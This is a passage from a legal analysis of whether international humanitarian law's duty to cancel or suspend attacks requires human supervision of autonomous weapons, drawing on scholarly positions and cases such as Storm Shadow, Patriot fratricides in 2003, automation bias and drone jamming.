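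However, the scheme fits the duty to cancel awkwardly, because it ranks weapons by who selects the target. A missile that locks on to a tank chosen by a soldier belongs at level 1, the highest, even if nobody can stop it after launch. So does a salvo of missiles that divide a particular line of tanks among themselves, because a human chose that line. The British Brimstone missile fails under the scheme when set to search an area for targets, because the missile makes the final selection.

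Amoroso and Tamburrini point out that in 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a version of the missile that let a human pick the target with a laser, because the existing one did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. Rules of engagement are a force's own orders about when it may fire. They are often stricter than the law, so the episode is weak evidence of a legal duty.

They want human control to serve three purposes. One, which bears directly on cancelling an attack, is to act as a fail-safe that prevents a malfunctioning weapon from attacking civilians or causing excessive harm. They note that researchers have tricked image-recognition systems into mistaking school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles. Image recognition has improved a great deal since then, but their argument still applies, because a weapon with a better average record than soldiers could still make a mistake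 that a person would have noticed at once. They conclude only that it is "questionable" whether an attacker who removes human judgement and supervision has taken all feasible precautions.

The other two purposes are to ensure that someone can be held responsible for war crimes and that a moral agent makes life-and-death decisions. These would be reasons for human control even if Article 57 did not exist. Amoroso and Tamburrini propose their scheme as content for a future treaty and as a guide for national weapons reviews, so it is not evidence that the duty to cancel already requires level 4. Their scheme fits the qualified supervision reading, because the control it requires varies and it accepts some weapons that nobody can stop. It is stricter than either supervision reading about who may select a target.

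### Who holds the strict reading?

A sentence in *Targeting people*, Maya Brehm's 2019 policy note for Article 36, comes closest to the strict supervision reading. Brehm writes that an attacker "must be in a position to assess the expected civilian harm" and to suspend or cancel the attack to prevent disproportionate harm. The sentence covers all attackers and all weapons, with no exception for cases where this is not feasible.

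This sentence is weak support for such a demanding rule. Brehm lists the rule among those that are "generally accepted" and gives no argument for it, since the note is mainly about whether autonomous weapons should target people at all. Brehm also doesn't say how long the attacker must remain able to cancel. The rule might require only that attackers can assess the likely harm and call off the attack until they fire, as a howitzer crew can.

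Brehm makes a better argument for the fourth premise elsewhere in the note, objecting to "fettering one's discretion" by binding decisions in advance in an algorithm. The phrase is familiar from administrative law, under which officials with discretion may not tie themselves to a rule so rigid that they stop considering individual cases. This analogy fits autonomous weapons better than the car without brakes does, because officials go wrong when they bind themselves, before any difficult case arrives, just as a commander would go wrong when activating the weapon. But officials may follow a general policy if they remain willing to consider exceptions, and soldiers give up some discretion whenever they fire. To serve as a rule for war, the analogy would need a limit, which Brehm does not supply.

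JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026), a commentary on a legal news site, describes a spectrum of possible requirements, from humans being able to cancel, suspend or modify attacks to humans having direct control and supervision "at all times". It favours the stricter end for autonomous weapons only, with supervision throughout the operation and the ability to intervene. It presents this as the preferable policy because of AI's weaknesses, such as gender and racial bias. Such bias is a good reason to supervise a weapon that picks out people, but not one that homes in on radar.

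## What is the case that the duty requires no supervision?

The opposing case begins with the wording of the cancellation clause. Its supporters, like the supporters of supervision, rarely write out the whole argument, but it amounts to this:

1. The duty arises only if it becomes apparent that an attack is unlawful.
2. Once it arises, people have to do only what is feasible.
3. The duty governs how people conduct attacks, not how engineers design weapons.

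It follows that the duty obliges nobody to own or use a weapon with an abort capability.

On this view, an officer whose missile has no receiver is like the bystander who can't swim. The officer can't call the missile off, and so does not break the clause when it hits the depot.

The first premise comes straight from the treaty. It leaves open whether anyone has to keep watch, which depends on the duties of verification and constant care.

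The second point faces the objection that it was feasible, a week earlier, to load a missile that had a receiver. The definition of "feasible" suggests an answer. It refers to the circumstances "ruling at the time", and for a duty to cancel, that time is presumably when someone learns about the bus. By then the missile either has a receiver or doesn't. Loading it was an earlier decision, and Article 57 has a separate clause about choosing weapons. This seems the better reading of the cancellation clause, but it moves the argument to the clause on choosing weapons, which may itself require the missile with the receiver.

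For the third premise, supporters can cite Paul Ney, then the general counsel of the US Defense Department, whose 2019 speech Jensen quotes at length. Ney said that the existing treaties "do not seek to enhance 'human control' as such". On his account, their aims are distinction, proportionality and feasible precautions, and human control is one useful means of achieving them. This describes the treaties fairly, but a means becomes compulsory when nothing else will achieve the end. Ney's point therefore does not rule out cases in which an attack can stay lawful only if a human is able to switch the weapon off.

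### Schmitt and Thurnher: a limit from another clause

Schmitt and Thurnher, who both taught law at the US Naval War College, wrote *Out of the Loop* (2013) in response to a Human Rights Watch report that had called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. They list cancelling an attack among the precautions in Article 57 and say that each "applies fully" to autonomous weapons. They then discuss verification, the choice of target and the choice of weapon, but do not discuss the duty to cancel any further.

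Their account of feasibility nevertheless shows how the duty would work. They equate feasibility with reasonableness, so an attacker must accept more risk to spare civilians only if a reasonable attacker in similar circumstances would. Their example is a drone that could narrow down the enemy's position before an autonomous weapon goes in. The attacker need not send the drone if the enemy would probably shoot it down and it would add little to identification. Sending it is also not feasible if it is needed against more valuable targets elsewhere. The same test would determine whether a commander must keep a drone over the radar truck's district all afternoon.

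An army could abuse this test by calling supervision infeasible when it is only inconvenient. Besides jamming and speed, Schmitt and Thurnher cite the large crews that supervised aircraft need (at least 55 people for one Predator drone, by some estimates) as a reason for taking humans out of targeting decisions. An army that buys unsupervised weapons for these reasons could later use them to argue that supervising the weapons isn't feasible.

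Schmitt and Thurnher's safeguard is the clause on choosing weapons, which they call the key to the whole controversy. They say the law forbids using an autonomous weapon that would probably cause more civilian harm than a human-controlled one, if the controlled weapon is just as likely to succeed and puts its operator at no significant risk. They then restate the rule more strictly, saying that an attacker may use an autonomous weapon only to achieve what no other readily available, less harmful system could. The restatement omits the risk to the operator, but they probably mean the original version.

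Even the milder version would require a commander who has two radar-seeking weapons, alike except that one has a data link, to use the linked one over a populated district if someone could use the link to spare civilians. Supporters of supervision want this result, and it doesn't depend on the cancellation clause. But the rule requires comparing the available weapons, so it doesn't always favour human control. Schmitt and Thurnher point out that an autonomous weapon might have better sensors than any crewed aircraft on hand, or carry non-lethal weapons that the aircraft lacks, in which case the same rule could oblige the commander to use it.

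They also describe how a programmer or commander can give the weapon "shut-down criteria" in advance, such as a maximum level of civilian harm for each kind of target. The weapon disengages or consults an operator if an attack would exceed that limit. They think it would generally be reasonable in intense fighting to set the limit for an enemy tank at one civilian. If destroying a tank would not justify that much harm at some stage of the war, the commander should not use a weapon with that fixed limit. If the limit is adjustable, an operator could lower it while the weapon is in flight after a report of displaced civilians nearby.

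Such settings go out of date. Schmitt and Thurnher hold that the decision to use a weapon generally becomes less reasonable the longer it has been since a human last programmed it. For example, people in a neighbourhood may change how they move around after a planner has studied them but before the weapon strikes. Commanders who expect to lose contact with a weapon, because it will operate underwater or under heavy jamming, should assume that launch is their last chance to exercise judgement.

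This limits the feasible-action reading considerably, since a commander could justify a half-hour search more easily than one lasting until evening. But it does not protect the passengers at three o'clock. If using the weapon was reasonable given what the commander could foresee at noon, the commander has complied with the law even though the bus is destroyed.

### Trumbull: human duties and scattered knowledge

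Someone can accept that the law binds people rather than machines without requiring supervision, as Trumbull (2020) shows in *Autonomous Weapons*. Trumbull, a US State Department lawyer writing in a personal capacity, holds that IHL places its obligations on humans and that these obligations "cannot be delegated to machines". Trumbull is closer to the ICRC than to Jensen on who must obey the law, but thinks that existing law can regulate autonomous weapons without a ban.

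According to *Autonomous Weapons Under International Humanitarian Law*, The Regulatory Review's summary of the article, Trumbull argues that responsibility shifts from the soldier with the gun to the people who develop and deploy the weapon. The legal test is whether their decisions were reasonable given the information available at the time, regardless of what happened afterwards. On that approach, a human can bear the whole duty and discharge much of it before launch. The ICRC could reply that the duty to cancel exists to deal with information that arrives later, so a reasonable decision to launch can't settle what someone must do when that information arrives.

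Trumbull also identifies a "distributed knowledge problem". A commander who uses an autonomous weapon relies on programmers, testers, intelligence units, satellite images, weather forecasters and the weapon's own sensors. Trumbull worries that this makes it hard to hold any individual accountable. Spreading knowledge this way also complicates the feasible-action reading, which makes the duty depend on what someone knows. Suppose a drone crew sees the bus, a signals analyst notices the radar come on, and only the commander knows that a radar-seeking weapon is overhead. Together they know enough to call off the strike, but the need to do so isn't apparent to any of them because no one has all the facts.

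So an army could prevent the duty from arising by not giving its people a way to pass on warnings, even if nobody deliberately avoided information. To avoid this result, the feasible-action reading has to treat the duty of constant care as covering how an army passes on warnings. The army would still not have to supervise each weapon, but it would have to do more than wait for a warning to reach the commander.

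### Do Jensen's claims fit together?

Opponents of mandatory supervision can quote Jensen more easily than any other writer. Jensen argues that the law should demand the "best application possible" of its rules, rather than the best that humans can manage. Jensen borrows an example from the scholar Merel Ekelhof, in which an F-16 pilot bombs a position through bad weather. The pilot can't see the target and has done no legal analysis, but relies on the briefing, the aircraft's computer and the people who approved the strike. Jensen takes this to show that control in a modern force is already spread among many people. The example does show this, but headquarters could still radio the pilot to call off the attack before the bomb is released.

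Jensen holds that the duty to cancel ends at launch and accepts that some attacks are impossible to stop after that. Jensen quotes Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, who say this has been true of projectiles since a human first threw a rock in anger. Yet Jensen also says that all autonomous weapons "must have the capacity to cancel or suspend an attack", based on evidence they receive from outside or develop themselves.

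Jensen calls the capacity to cancel both a legal requirement and "at least in part a design requirement", which states would test when they review a new weapon. This contradicts the third premise of the feasible-action reading. The requirement also needs explaining, because a duty that ends at launch seems to give no reason to require this capacity in an autonomous weapon that has already taken off.

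One explanation is that an autonomous weapon "launches" its attack only when it commits to a target. The radar-seeking weapon that takes off at noon would then be searching until three, and its attack would start with the dive. It would need the capacity to cancel while it searches but not while it dives, just as a missile strike must be cancellable before firing but not after. The ICRC instead treats activation as the start of the attack, but nothing in Jensen's article rules out this explanation.

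Another explanation starts from Jensen's main argument, that Article 57 prescribes an analysis and that a machine may perform it. If a machine takes over the targeter's work, it should take over all of it, including the decision to stop. A shell takes over none of that work, because the people who fired the shell have already done it. The two explanations are compatible, and together they make Jensen's position coherent.

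It is still unclear how much equipment Jensen requires. If evidence from either the weapon's own sensors or an outside message is enough, a weapon that can recognise a bus by itself needs no radio. If the weapon must be able to respond to both, it also needs a receiver for warnings about the bus, and a weapon designed to work without communications would fail the requirement. A weapon that senses only radar emissions would probably fail on either reading, because it cannot detect the bus.

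Jensen's supporting example, from the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, doesn't help to choose between them. In it, attackers have prepared a cyber attack and are waiting for approval while an operator continuously monitors the target network, and they must tell the commander about any material change. The human is keeping watch before launch, when nobody denies that an attacker can still cancel, so the example doesn't support a rule about what every autonomous weapon must be able to do after launch.

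Jensen therefore only partly supports the feasible-action reading. Jensen requires no human supervisor but is stricter about equipment than the ICRC, which would accept a self-destruct mechanism in a weapon that nobody can supervise. A state that cites Jensen's article to argue that supervision isn't required would also have to explain why it may use an autonomous weapon that can neither call off its own attack nor receive an order to do so.

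### Does the reading reward not looking?

The most serious objection to the feasible-action reading is that if the duty depends on knowledge, an army can gain a legal advantage by knowing less. Suppose one army buys radar-seeking missiles with a camera and a data link, and another buys a cheaper model with neither. When the bus stops beside the radar truck, the first army's crew can see it and must divert the missile. If they ignore the screen, they break the law. The second army destroys the bus without violating the cancellation clause. The army that spent more on protecting civilians has therefore given itself more ways to break the law, and a legal adviser concerned only with avoiding liability might recommend the cheaper missile.

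Other rules answer part of this objection. If the first army's crew switches the camera off, Quéguiner's ban on wilful blindness applies. If the army leaves its linked missiles in the depot and fires unlinked ones, the clause on choosing weapons applies. The ICRC says that the use of an autonomous weapon cannot itself justify skipping a feasible precaution, including one that "would have been feasible had the attacker chosen another means". Its example is a weapon that selects and strikes targets too fast for a human to intervene. If the attacker could feasibly have used a slower weapon that let someone intervene and reduce the harm to civilians, the law may require the slower weapon.

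The ICRC also quotes an International Law Association study group on the "obligation to continually validate the nature of a proposed target". The study group was objecting to armies that classify whole types of object as targets in advance. If attackers have this obligation, they can breach it by failing to look, even if a reason to cancel the attack never becomes apparent. Supporters of the feasible-action reading can accept the obligation if it requires attackers to validate targets only as far as is feasible.

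The army that never bought the linked missile is a harder case. Quéguiner says states need not own sophisticated reconnaissance equipment, and Schmitt and Thurnher compare an autonomous weapon only with others that are "readily available". The obvious place to object to buying a missile without a link is the legal review required by Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, in which states must determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Jensen says reviewers should test whether an autonomous weapon can cancel an attack. But Schmitt and Thurnher say reviewers consider only a weapon's intended use and leave out proportionality, because it depends on the situation. A reviewer who followed them would have no obvious reason to reject the cheaper missile for lacking a link.

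In practice the incentive to choose blind weapons may be weak, because armies have their own reasons for wanting to see what they are about to hit, such as avoiding decoys. It may also be right to ask less of a poorly equipped army, just as a village clinic isn't negligent for having no scanner. But that comparison doesn't fit a rich state that chooses a blind weapon partly to avoid having to look.

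The objection shows that the feasible-action reading is tolerable only if lawyers take verification and the choice of weapons seriously, though it doesn't prove that the cancellation clause contains an implicit rule about equipment. Even if lawyers do, a state can avoid the duty to cancel by buying weapons that make cancellation infeasible. Criminal law offers some further protection. According to The Regulatory Review, Trumbull would treat recklessness as enough for liability where there was no clear intent to break the law. A commander who knows that buses use the road and arranges not to hear about them might well be reckless when activating the weapon.

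### McFarland: enough information and enough influence

Tim McFarland (2022), in *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks*, takes a position between the two camps. He agrees with opponents of a supervision requirement that IHL does not prescribe a particular type or degree of human intervention, but he argues that people must keep the practical ability to meet the obligations they normally bear. For this they need enough information about the attack, the weapon's behaviour and its surroundings, and enough influence over the weapon to respond when circumstances change.

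McFarland notes that some treaty provisions suggest a very high standard of supervision, but that in practice states often tolerate some inability to intervene. Crews can't guide every missile in flight, and armed forces leave mines in place for long periods without direct supervision. McFarland therefore proposes treating the requirement as risk management, in which the person responsible for a weapon has to watch for developments that would unacceptably increase the risk of a violation, and respond to them.

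Some of these risks also arise with manually operated weapons. Others are specific to autonomous ones, including the behaviour of complex software and automated systems' tendency to fail in situations their developers didn't prepare them for. McFarland also mentions "runaway failure", in which a weapon keeps malfunctioning and nobody can intervene. A soldier who misidentifies a vehicle may realise the mistake before firing again, but a faulty program could repeat it until the weapon runs out of ammunition.

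McFarland's approach has an advantage over a rule that someone must be watching. Such a rule would prohibit an unsupervised weapon that searches an empty stretch of sea for ten minutes, but not a supervised one that spends six hours over a town and gives its operator two seconds to veto each strike. Yet the first is probably much safer for civilians. The approach can take account of this difference, because autonomy may leave people less opportunity to intervene without making an unlawful result more likely.

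The weakness is that "enough" depends on what the duty to cancel requires, which is the question in dispute. If the duty covers only what someone happens to learn, a user could meet it with very little information and no influence after launch, but a duty to keep watch until impact would require a great deal of both. McFarland's references to monitoring and responding suggest the more demanding duty, while the tolerance for unguided missiles suggests the less demanding one.

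Risk also looks different after a weapon is activated. At noon, a commander might reasonably accept a one-in-a-thousand chance that civilians will be near the radar. At three o'clock the bus is there, and the duty to cancel exists for cases like this, when a sensible estimate turns out to be wrong. If managing the risk includes responding to the bus, someone needs a link to the weapon; otherwise, something else has to make up for the lack of a link. For a missile, a short flight may be enough, since little can change in a few minutes. That doesn't work for mines, which may lie in the ground for months while people return to their farms.

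## Must a human do the cancelling, or can the weapon do it?

If nobody has a link to the radar-seeking weapon, only the weapon can abort its dive. Whether that would satisfy the duty to cancel depends on whether an attack must be stoppable after launch and whether a person must be the one to stop it. Writers often merge these two questions.

A weapon may be able to cancel an attack even when no human can. For example, nobody can divert a missile without a receiver, but its own software may break off the attack if its camera doesn't find the target. The strict supervision reading requires both that the weapon be able to cancel and that a human be able to make it do so, while the feasible-action reading requires neither. Jensen's position is that an autonomous weapon must be able to cancel but may do so on its own evidence, without a human.

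### The argument for a human

In the ICRC's view, no technical feature of a weapon fulfils the user's duty to take feasible precautions "in and of itself". This applies to self-deactivation mechanisms, sensor-based fuses and features that engineers may develop in future.

The ICRC objects to users who rely on a weapon's technical features and skip a precaution they could have taken. For example, a commander whose weapon can recognise buses should still find out whether a bus route crosses the district. The ICRC does not object to a weapon that breaks off its own attack, and it says technical features are directly relevant when a user chooses between autonomous weapons.

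Some states go further and hold that only people can make the evaluation needed to verify a target, and that fail-safes and self-destruct mechanisms are no substitute for it (Sari 2026, *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*). If the same is true of cancelling an attack, a weapon that aborts by itself may spare civilians without fulfilling anyone's duty to cancel.

The words "becomes apparent" seem to help this side, because a fact is normally apparent to somebody, and a sensor reading that nobody sees is apparent to no one. But if facts can become apparent only to people, the duty to cancel never arises while an unsupervised weapon is out of contact, and its user can't breach it. It makes more sense to treat whatever the weapon's sensors detect as apparent to its user. Then an army whose weapon detects a school bus and strikes anyway can't defend itself by saying that no human was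 looking at the data.

### Sari's case that a machine may verify a target

Aurel Sari, an international lawyer at the University of Exeter, writes about verifying targets rather than cancelling attacks. Sari divides verification into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, classifying the target legally, and confirming that the object about to be hit is that target.

With a weapon like the Israeli Harpy, people and the machine share these tasks. Before launch, people decide that hostile air-defence radars are military objectives and set how closely a signal must match the stored examples. The weapon then detects emissions, compares them with its library and selects one emitter. There is no particular target until it does, so on Sari's account nobody can finish verifying the target when the weapon is activated.

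The ICRC wants people to complete the legal assessment by the time a weapon is activated. Sari objects that the decision whether to cancel an attack can be made only after activation, so if people must make every legal determination, no autonomous weapon could ever be lawful. A few scholars accept that conclusion, but the ICRC and most states do not. Sari therefore rejects the premise that a machine may never make a legal assessment.

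The ICRC can fairly reply that a commander who knows that every radar in a district is a hostile military radar can judge the next strike in advance, without knowing which radar it will hit. This is true only if the commander knows the district that well and it doesn't change, which is why the ICRC wants tight limits on area and time.

Sari also argues from the text of Article 57, which specifies who must verify targets but not what tools they may use. Sari adds that the French phrase for "those who plan or decide" is not confined to natural persons, but this is weak evidence, since the delegates of 1977 were hardly thinking of software. Damian Copeland, who has written on the legal review of autonomous weapons, argues that rules about "doubt" were written with human thought in mind. Sari replies, more convincingly, that the rule on doubt prescribes what to do when information falls short,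 and that a weapon which holds fire below a set level of confidence follows that rule.

Because attackers must do "everything feasible" to verify a target, Sari thinks that, other things being equal, people must take part in verification wherever this is feasible and they would be more reliable than the machine. An army may leave verification wholly to a machine only if the machine can meet the required standard of certainty and the military benefit of relying on it outweighs the likely humanitarian harm.

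### What carries over to cancelling

The wording of Article 57(2) gives more support for letting a weapon cancel an attack than for letting it verify targets. Sari cites the military lawyer William Boothby, who thinks the article's passive wording leaves open whether a human or a machine takes the precautions. The verification clause applies to the people who plan or decide upon an attack, but the cancellation clause doesn't specify who must cancel it.

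Sari's limit also applies here, because under Rule 19 an army must do everything feasible to cancel an unlawful attack. If a person watching through a data link would notice the bus and the weapon would not, an army that has the link should use it.

Letting software call off a strike is also usually safer than letting it choose one. If it wrongly accepts a target, civilians may die, whereas wrongly calling off a strike usually loses the army a missile and an opportunity. However, if a ship's gun wrongly holds its fire, the crew may die.

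But the reasons for cancelling an attack are harder to specify in advance than the test for verifying a target. A programmer can define quite precisely how a radar-seeking weapon should check whether a signal comes from a hostile air-defence radar. The reasons for cancelling might include a bus, a surrender, a field hospital that opened that morning or refugees sheltering behind the truck. Nobody can list them all, and a weapon can respond only to those that its sensors and software cover.

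Cancelling an attack because it would cause excessive civilian harm also requires weighing lives against military advantage, which Sari thinks current AI systems can't do well enough. Sari describes three ways around this. The weapon can send what its sensors detect to people, though this will probably slow the attack down. Engineers can try to automate the weighing, or they can program the weapon to disengage as soon as it detects any risk to civilians.

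The last option amounts to setting Schmitt and Thurnher's shut-down limit at zero. The weapon breaks off its attack whenever it detects a bus, so it doesn't have to calculate whether the deaths on board would be excessive. This is stricter than proportionality, which allows some civilian harm, and it would make the weapon much less useful. Sari adds that avoiding all damage to civilian objects will be harder for a weapon than avoiding civilians, presumably because most places where people fight contain civilian houses or cars.

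### How a missile calls off its own attack

The Storm Shadow, a British and French cruise missile launched from aircraft, shows what a built-in check can do. It is not an autonomous weapon, because people choose its target before launch. According to AINonline's *Combat Debut for Typhoon/Storm Shadow Pairing* (2021), nobody can change its targeting in flight, but it can abandon an attack by itself. That article and a 2005 defence contracts bulletin on the site of BiP Solutions together give the sequence:

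1. Before the aircraft takes off, its crew or ground staff load the target's details into the missile's computer.
2. After release, the missile unfolds its wings and flies low towards the target, navigating by GPS and by comparing the ground below with stored terrain profiles.
3. Near the target it climbs, drops its nose cone and uncovers an infrared camera. Software compares the camera's view with stored images of the target area.
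4. If the two match, the missile dives, and the software repeats the comparison with sharper images to refine the aim.
5. If the software can't identify the target and the risk of collateral damage is high, the missile flies to a crash point that planners chose beforehand.

Neither account mentions a sensor that could estimate the danger to civilians, so planners presumably assess that risk before launch. The wording of the last step suggests that the missile might attack without a match if planners had judged the risk low. People have therefore done much of the cancelling in advance by setting the conditions under which the missile aborts, much as an officer might tell a patrol to turn back if the bridge is down.

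The check can detect some cases in which the missile is about to hit the wrong thing, but it can't detect that the intended building should no longer be attacked.

| What happens before impact | Ground for cancelling | Would the image check stop the missile? |
|---|---|---|
| A navigation error takes the missile towards a block of flats | The target is not military | Probably, if the flats look different from the stored images |
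| The army has moved out of its headquarters and a clinic has moved in | The target is protected | No, if the building looks the same |
| A school bus parks beside the headquarters | Civilian harm would be excessive | No, unless the bus happens to spoil the match |

Such a check would not have prevented the American strikes on ICRC warehouses in Afghanistan, because the crews had aimed their bombs at those buildings.

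The Royal Air Force relied on people to check for nearby civilians when its Typhoon jets first used the Storm Shadow missile in action, against caves in northern Iraq in March 2021. Iraqi forces watched the area beforehand, and the pilots looked for signs of civilians before they fired. AINonline notes that the mission did not need the missile's long range. At 250 kilometres, a Storm Shadow would fly for about a quarter of an hour after the last moment when anyone could act on a warning.

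### One minute in a Patriot battery

A human supervisor could in principle detect everything in the table. The best-documented test of whether supervisors do so in practice involves the Patriot, an American air-defence system whose software classifies approaching aircraft and missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft. The cancellation clause did not apply because the dead were airmen, not civilians, but the crews faced a supervisor's central task, which is to notice that the computer has misidentified something and stop the shot.

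The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes the first case. On the night of 22 March a Tornado bomber was descending towards its base in Kuwait when its flight path met the Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, the kind that homes in on radars. A symbol on the Patriot crew's screen showed one coming straight at them. They sent an electronic challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but the Tornado's equipment had an unnoticed fault and did not reply. The Patriot crew fired, killing both airmen.

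The crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed. But the US Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and drilled them on generic threats more than on false alarms. The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, although the inquiry thought they should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace. The inquiry thought a better picture would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft.

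American investigators found no negligence. They concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). This makes the case more worrying as evidence about supervision, because competent people did what the army had taught them and still shot down an ally.

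In the second case, a Patriot unit mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and killed the pilot. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a study for the US Army Research Laboratory, counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units during the invasion. Nine destroyed ballistic missiles and two (18%) destroyed friendly aircraft. The sample is small and includes only occasions when a crew fired, so it omits any aircraft that crews saved by overruling the computer. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) reports that an American jet also misidentified a Patriot radar and fired on it.

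Hawley puts most of the blame on decisions made years before the war. Operational tests had shown that the software could misclassify aircraft, but developers did not fully fix the problem and the warnings did not reach crew training. Designers had automated most of the work and left operators to handle whatever the machine could not, without checking whether they could. The army then put inexperienced staff in key positions and trained them by rote.

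Hawley's team and the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, both recommended more effective human control and better training rather than leaving the job to the machine. But the Tornado's crew died even though people, not software, decided to fire. Those people had more control than a supervisor who can only veto a weapon's choices. A programmed delay might have saved the Tornado's crew without any human judgement, but if the target had been a real anti-radiation missile, the delay could have killed the Patriot crew.

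### Will a supervisor disagree with the machine?

Hawley blamed automation bias, an unwarranted reliance on an automated system that leads people to stop monitoring it properly and accept its recommendations without thinking. A supervisor with this bias may have a working off switch, a clear understanding of the situation and plenty of time, and still not intervene.

In two experiments reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, participants in a simulation identified people as enemies or civilian allies. A robot then gave its opinion, and participants could change their answer. The robot's opinions were random, yet they reduced participants' accuracy by about 20% in both experiments.

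One result is more encouraging for supporters of supervision. Participants were less willing to change their minds after identifying someone as a civilian than after identifying someone as an enemy. This suggests that bad advice to hold fire may sway people more than bad advice to kill. If that holds in war, supervisors' mistakes will tend to spare people, which is the better kind of mistake under a duty to cancel attacks.

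But participants made their own identification before they heard the robot's, and those who were right at first were less likely to change their answer. The supervisor of an autonomous weapon usually sees the machine's choice first, and may never form an independent view. On the other hand, no army would knowingly field a weapon whose identifications were random, and a soldier might learn to distrust one that was often wrong.

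Soldiers may also behave differently from other people. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares the US Military Academy with the general public, notes that research on militaries is still limited. Military participants in some earlier studies trusted AI in theory but were cautious about how armies should use and oversee it. The paper also examines algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice. A supervisor with that tendency would call off too many lawful strikes, which would hinder the military but be mostly safe for civilians.

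The same study warns that the need for faster decisions could lead officers to hand authority to AI systems they know make errors. It also distinguishes operators' own mistakes from cases in which standard procedures require them to follow an algorithm uncritically. The Patriot crews' training came close to requiring this, and an army can't claim much credit for human supervision if it trains the supervisors not to question the machine.

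### When the link fails

A remote supervisor also needs a working link, and the war in Ukraine has shown how easily an enemy can break one. Both sides jam the radio signals that pilots use to steer small attack drones, and pilots often lose the picture just before the drone reaches its target, when a bystander would be easiest to see. Both armies have responded with drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming doesn't affect, and with software that keeps a drone flying at a target its pilot has already picked.

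Of these two answers to jamming, only the cable preserves the pilot's ability to cancel the attack. It keeps the pilot in contact with the drone, so a pilot who sees a child run out can still steer it away. The software lets the drone finish the last seconds of its attack after the pilot has lost contact and can no more call it back than a shell.

A built-in check does better than a person here. Storm Shadow's image matching needs no radio link, and The War Zone's *Crashed Storm Shadow Missile Falls Into Russian Hands* calls it impervious to radio-frequency jamming. An enemy may still be able to fool it. The same article suggests that Russia may have repainted its warships partly to confuse the image recognition in such missiles.

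Somebody also has to decide in advance whether a weapon that loses the link to its operator will carry on, fly home, or crash somewhere harmless. Civilians would be safest if the weapon stopped unless an operator kept renewing permission, but the enemy could then defeat it with a jammer. An army that expects jamming will therefore be tempted to let the weapon carry on. An army that does so can't count the operator as a safeguard for the part of the mission in which it expects to lose the link.

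### What a supervisor with seconds can add

A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers three kilometres in ten seconds, and one flying three times as fast takes just over three seconds. Someone waiting for a signal can press a button in well under a second, but an operator vetoing a strike has to notice the object, doubt the computer's label, find a reason for the doubt and act on it. The Patriot crew had a minute and did not manage this. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* cites research in which controllers of some AI-enabled weapons already felt outpaced and overwhelmed, and warns that a pilot rushing through a drone's list of proposed targets might overlook one civilian aircraft among them.

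More time would not help much if the operator had no more information than the weapon. If both rely on the same radar track and the radar can't tell a Tornado from a missile, the operator can only guess whether the computer is wrong. An operator is most useful with information from another source, such as a flight plan, a second camera or a call from a drone crew who have seen the bus. Even a few seconds may then be enough, because the operator already has a reason to stop the attack and only has to press the switch.

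Without such information, a supervisor with a few seconds will rarely prevent the first mistaken strike, but can still prevent the next one. If a ship's gun fires at an airliner and misses, the operator can switch it off before it fires again. If an autonomous aircraft with six missiles hits a tractor it has classified as a tank, an operator who sees the wreck can ground the aircraft before it fires the other five. Stopping the weapon at that point prevents what McFarland calls runaway failure and satisfies the duty to suspend the rest of an attack. But a weapon that destroys itself on impact has no second strike to prevent. If it dives at the radar truck and the operator has two seconds and a radar symbol on a screen, the people on the bus are hardly safer than they would be with no supervisor.

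## Which existing weapons cannot be called off, and which would each reading outlaw?

Armed forces already use many weapons that nobody can stop after release. A round from a ship's gun is beyond control for a second or two, and a landmine possibly for decades. Whether each reading outlaws a weapon depends on how long that period lasts, who has chosen the target by the time control is lost, and whether anyone has a means of intervening.

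### Shells and unguided bombs

The M777, a towed howitzer in American service, fires an ordinary 155-millimetre shell up to 24.7 kilometres, according to its maker, BAE Systems. Army.ca Wiki's *M777*, an unofficial Canadian page, gives the shell's speed as it leaves the barrel as 827 metres a second. It would cover 24.7 kilometres in thirty seconds if it held that speed in a straight line. But the shell climbs in a high arc and loses speed to the air, so a shot at full range takes longer, probably more than a minute. Mortar bombs don't travel as far but climb more steeply. One that rises a kilometre takes nearly half a minute to go up and come down.

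People choose the target before firing. Often an observer near the front radios the location to the gun crew, who work out where to point the gun. The U.S. Army and Marine Corps' *Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Field Artillery Manual Cannon Gunnery* (1996) teaches crews to account for whatever makes one round fly differently from the next, which they have to do before firing because nobody can correct an ordinary shell in the air.

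Even if the battery stops firing when a bus arrives, many shells may already be in the air. BAE Systems gives the M777's maximum rate of fire as four rounds a minute. If each shell flies for a minute, a battery of six guns firing at that rate will have about twenty-four shells in the air when the observer calls a halt, and all of them will land.

The aircrew fixes an unguided bomb's aim at release, and nobody can influence the bomb during the 35 seconds or so it takes to fall from 6,000 metres. It may also land far from the target. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, writes in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, a 2021 paper for the Washington think tank CNAS, that half the bombs American aircraft dropped over Germany in the Second World War landed more than 3,300 feet (about a kilometre) from their aim points.

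### Why GPS guidance gives no power to recall

The Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM) is an American tail kit with movable fins that turns an unguided bomb into a GPS-guided one. Ground staff can load the target's coordinates before take-off, and the crew can change them in the air. According to the U.S. Navy's *Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM)*, the aircraft passes the data to the bomb before release, and the bomb then steers itself to the coordinates.

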